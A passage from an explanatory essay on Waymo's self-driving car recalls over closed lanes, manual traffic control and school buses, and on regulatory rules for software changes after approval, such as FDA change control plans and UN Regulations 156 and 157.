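Closed lanes were already a listed condition by November, since Waymo had recalled its cars over them in June. But the entry "closed lane" covers many situations. A closure can be a sign at a ramp or a row of cones. In another incident that Rivers describes, police were driving slowly across a freeway to hold back traffic, and a Waymo car moved onto the shoulder to overtake them. A repair based on the first few kinds of closure may not work for the others, just as a fourth mode for wet ice does not cover a slightly less slippery road. The public accounts do not show whether this explains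 the November incidents or whether the June repair failed even on the kinds of closure it was meant for.

### Hand signals and school buses

The other November recall concerned people directing traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed a software update by 6 November, before it filed the recall.

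Of these cases, this one comes closest to an unanticipated condition. The software could follow hand signals and must often have dealt with blocked views, but it apparently had no adequate response to the two together. A human driver would know that an instruction to wait still applies when a truck passes in front of the officer. Designers could have found this combination through hazard analysis, by asking what happens if a command disappears too early.

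A later release can also introduce a fault. In September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop sign. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* limits the defect to software released on or after 20 August 2025 and before 5 November, which suggests that the August update introduced it. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the known violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

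None of these failures clearly involved a condition missing from Waymo's list. This is some evidence that unlisted conditions are not the main danger for a mature system, but the sample is biased. A company can recall its cars over a condition only after someone has identified it, and by then it looks as if it belonged on the list. Failures that nobody can explain are less likely to lead to a recall.

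Waymo also says that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The claim is compatible with this record, because closed lanes and floods make up a small part of all driving. An average over every trip is therefore little evidence of how the cars behave in those conditions.

### Rules for changes after approval

When a company repairs such a failure, the system in use is no longer the one it originally tested. In the United States, a significant change to a medical device's software normally requires a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2022, the law has also allowed the FDA to approve certain changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan.

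Under the FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, finalised in December 2024, a maker's plan for changing its device should describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. The maker can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. For example, the maker of software that finds strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it for additional types of scanner, and commit to a minimum accuracy on images not used in training.

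A plan of this kind suits changes that the maker can foresee, so it has the same weakness as a list of operating conditions. If an unanticipated condition requires a repair outside the plan, the maker has to apply again. The maker can reduce this problem by planning for changes that only make the system more cautious. A plan for the delivery vehicle might let the company lower speeds or exclude roads at any time, but require new approval before the vehicle drives faster or in more conditions. Waymo's first measures after the floods and the lane closures all made its vehicles more cautious, which is why it could take some of them within a day.

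Many countries outside the United States apply the United Nations rules for road vehicles, which require approval before sale. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's supervision. Regulation No. 156 requires carmakers to have an audited process for managing software updates and to check whether each update affects anything the original approval covered. If it does, the carmaker must return to the approval authority before releasing the update. UN working groups have also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving, based on a safety case, audits of the company's safety management and reports from vehicles in use.

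In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly acts after a defect appears. Waymo could therefore begin repairing its cars eight days after deciding on the June recall, without waiting for federal approval of the new software. A slower process would have left the old software in place longer or kept the cars off freeways. But the school-bus defect apparently arrived in an ordinary update, and violations continued after the next update was supposed to fix it. Checking updates before release might have caught both problems if the checks included school-bus encounters that Waymo had not used to develop the software.
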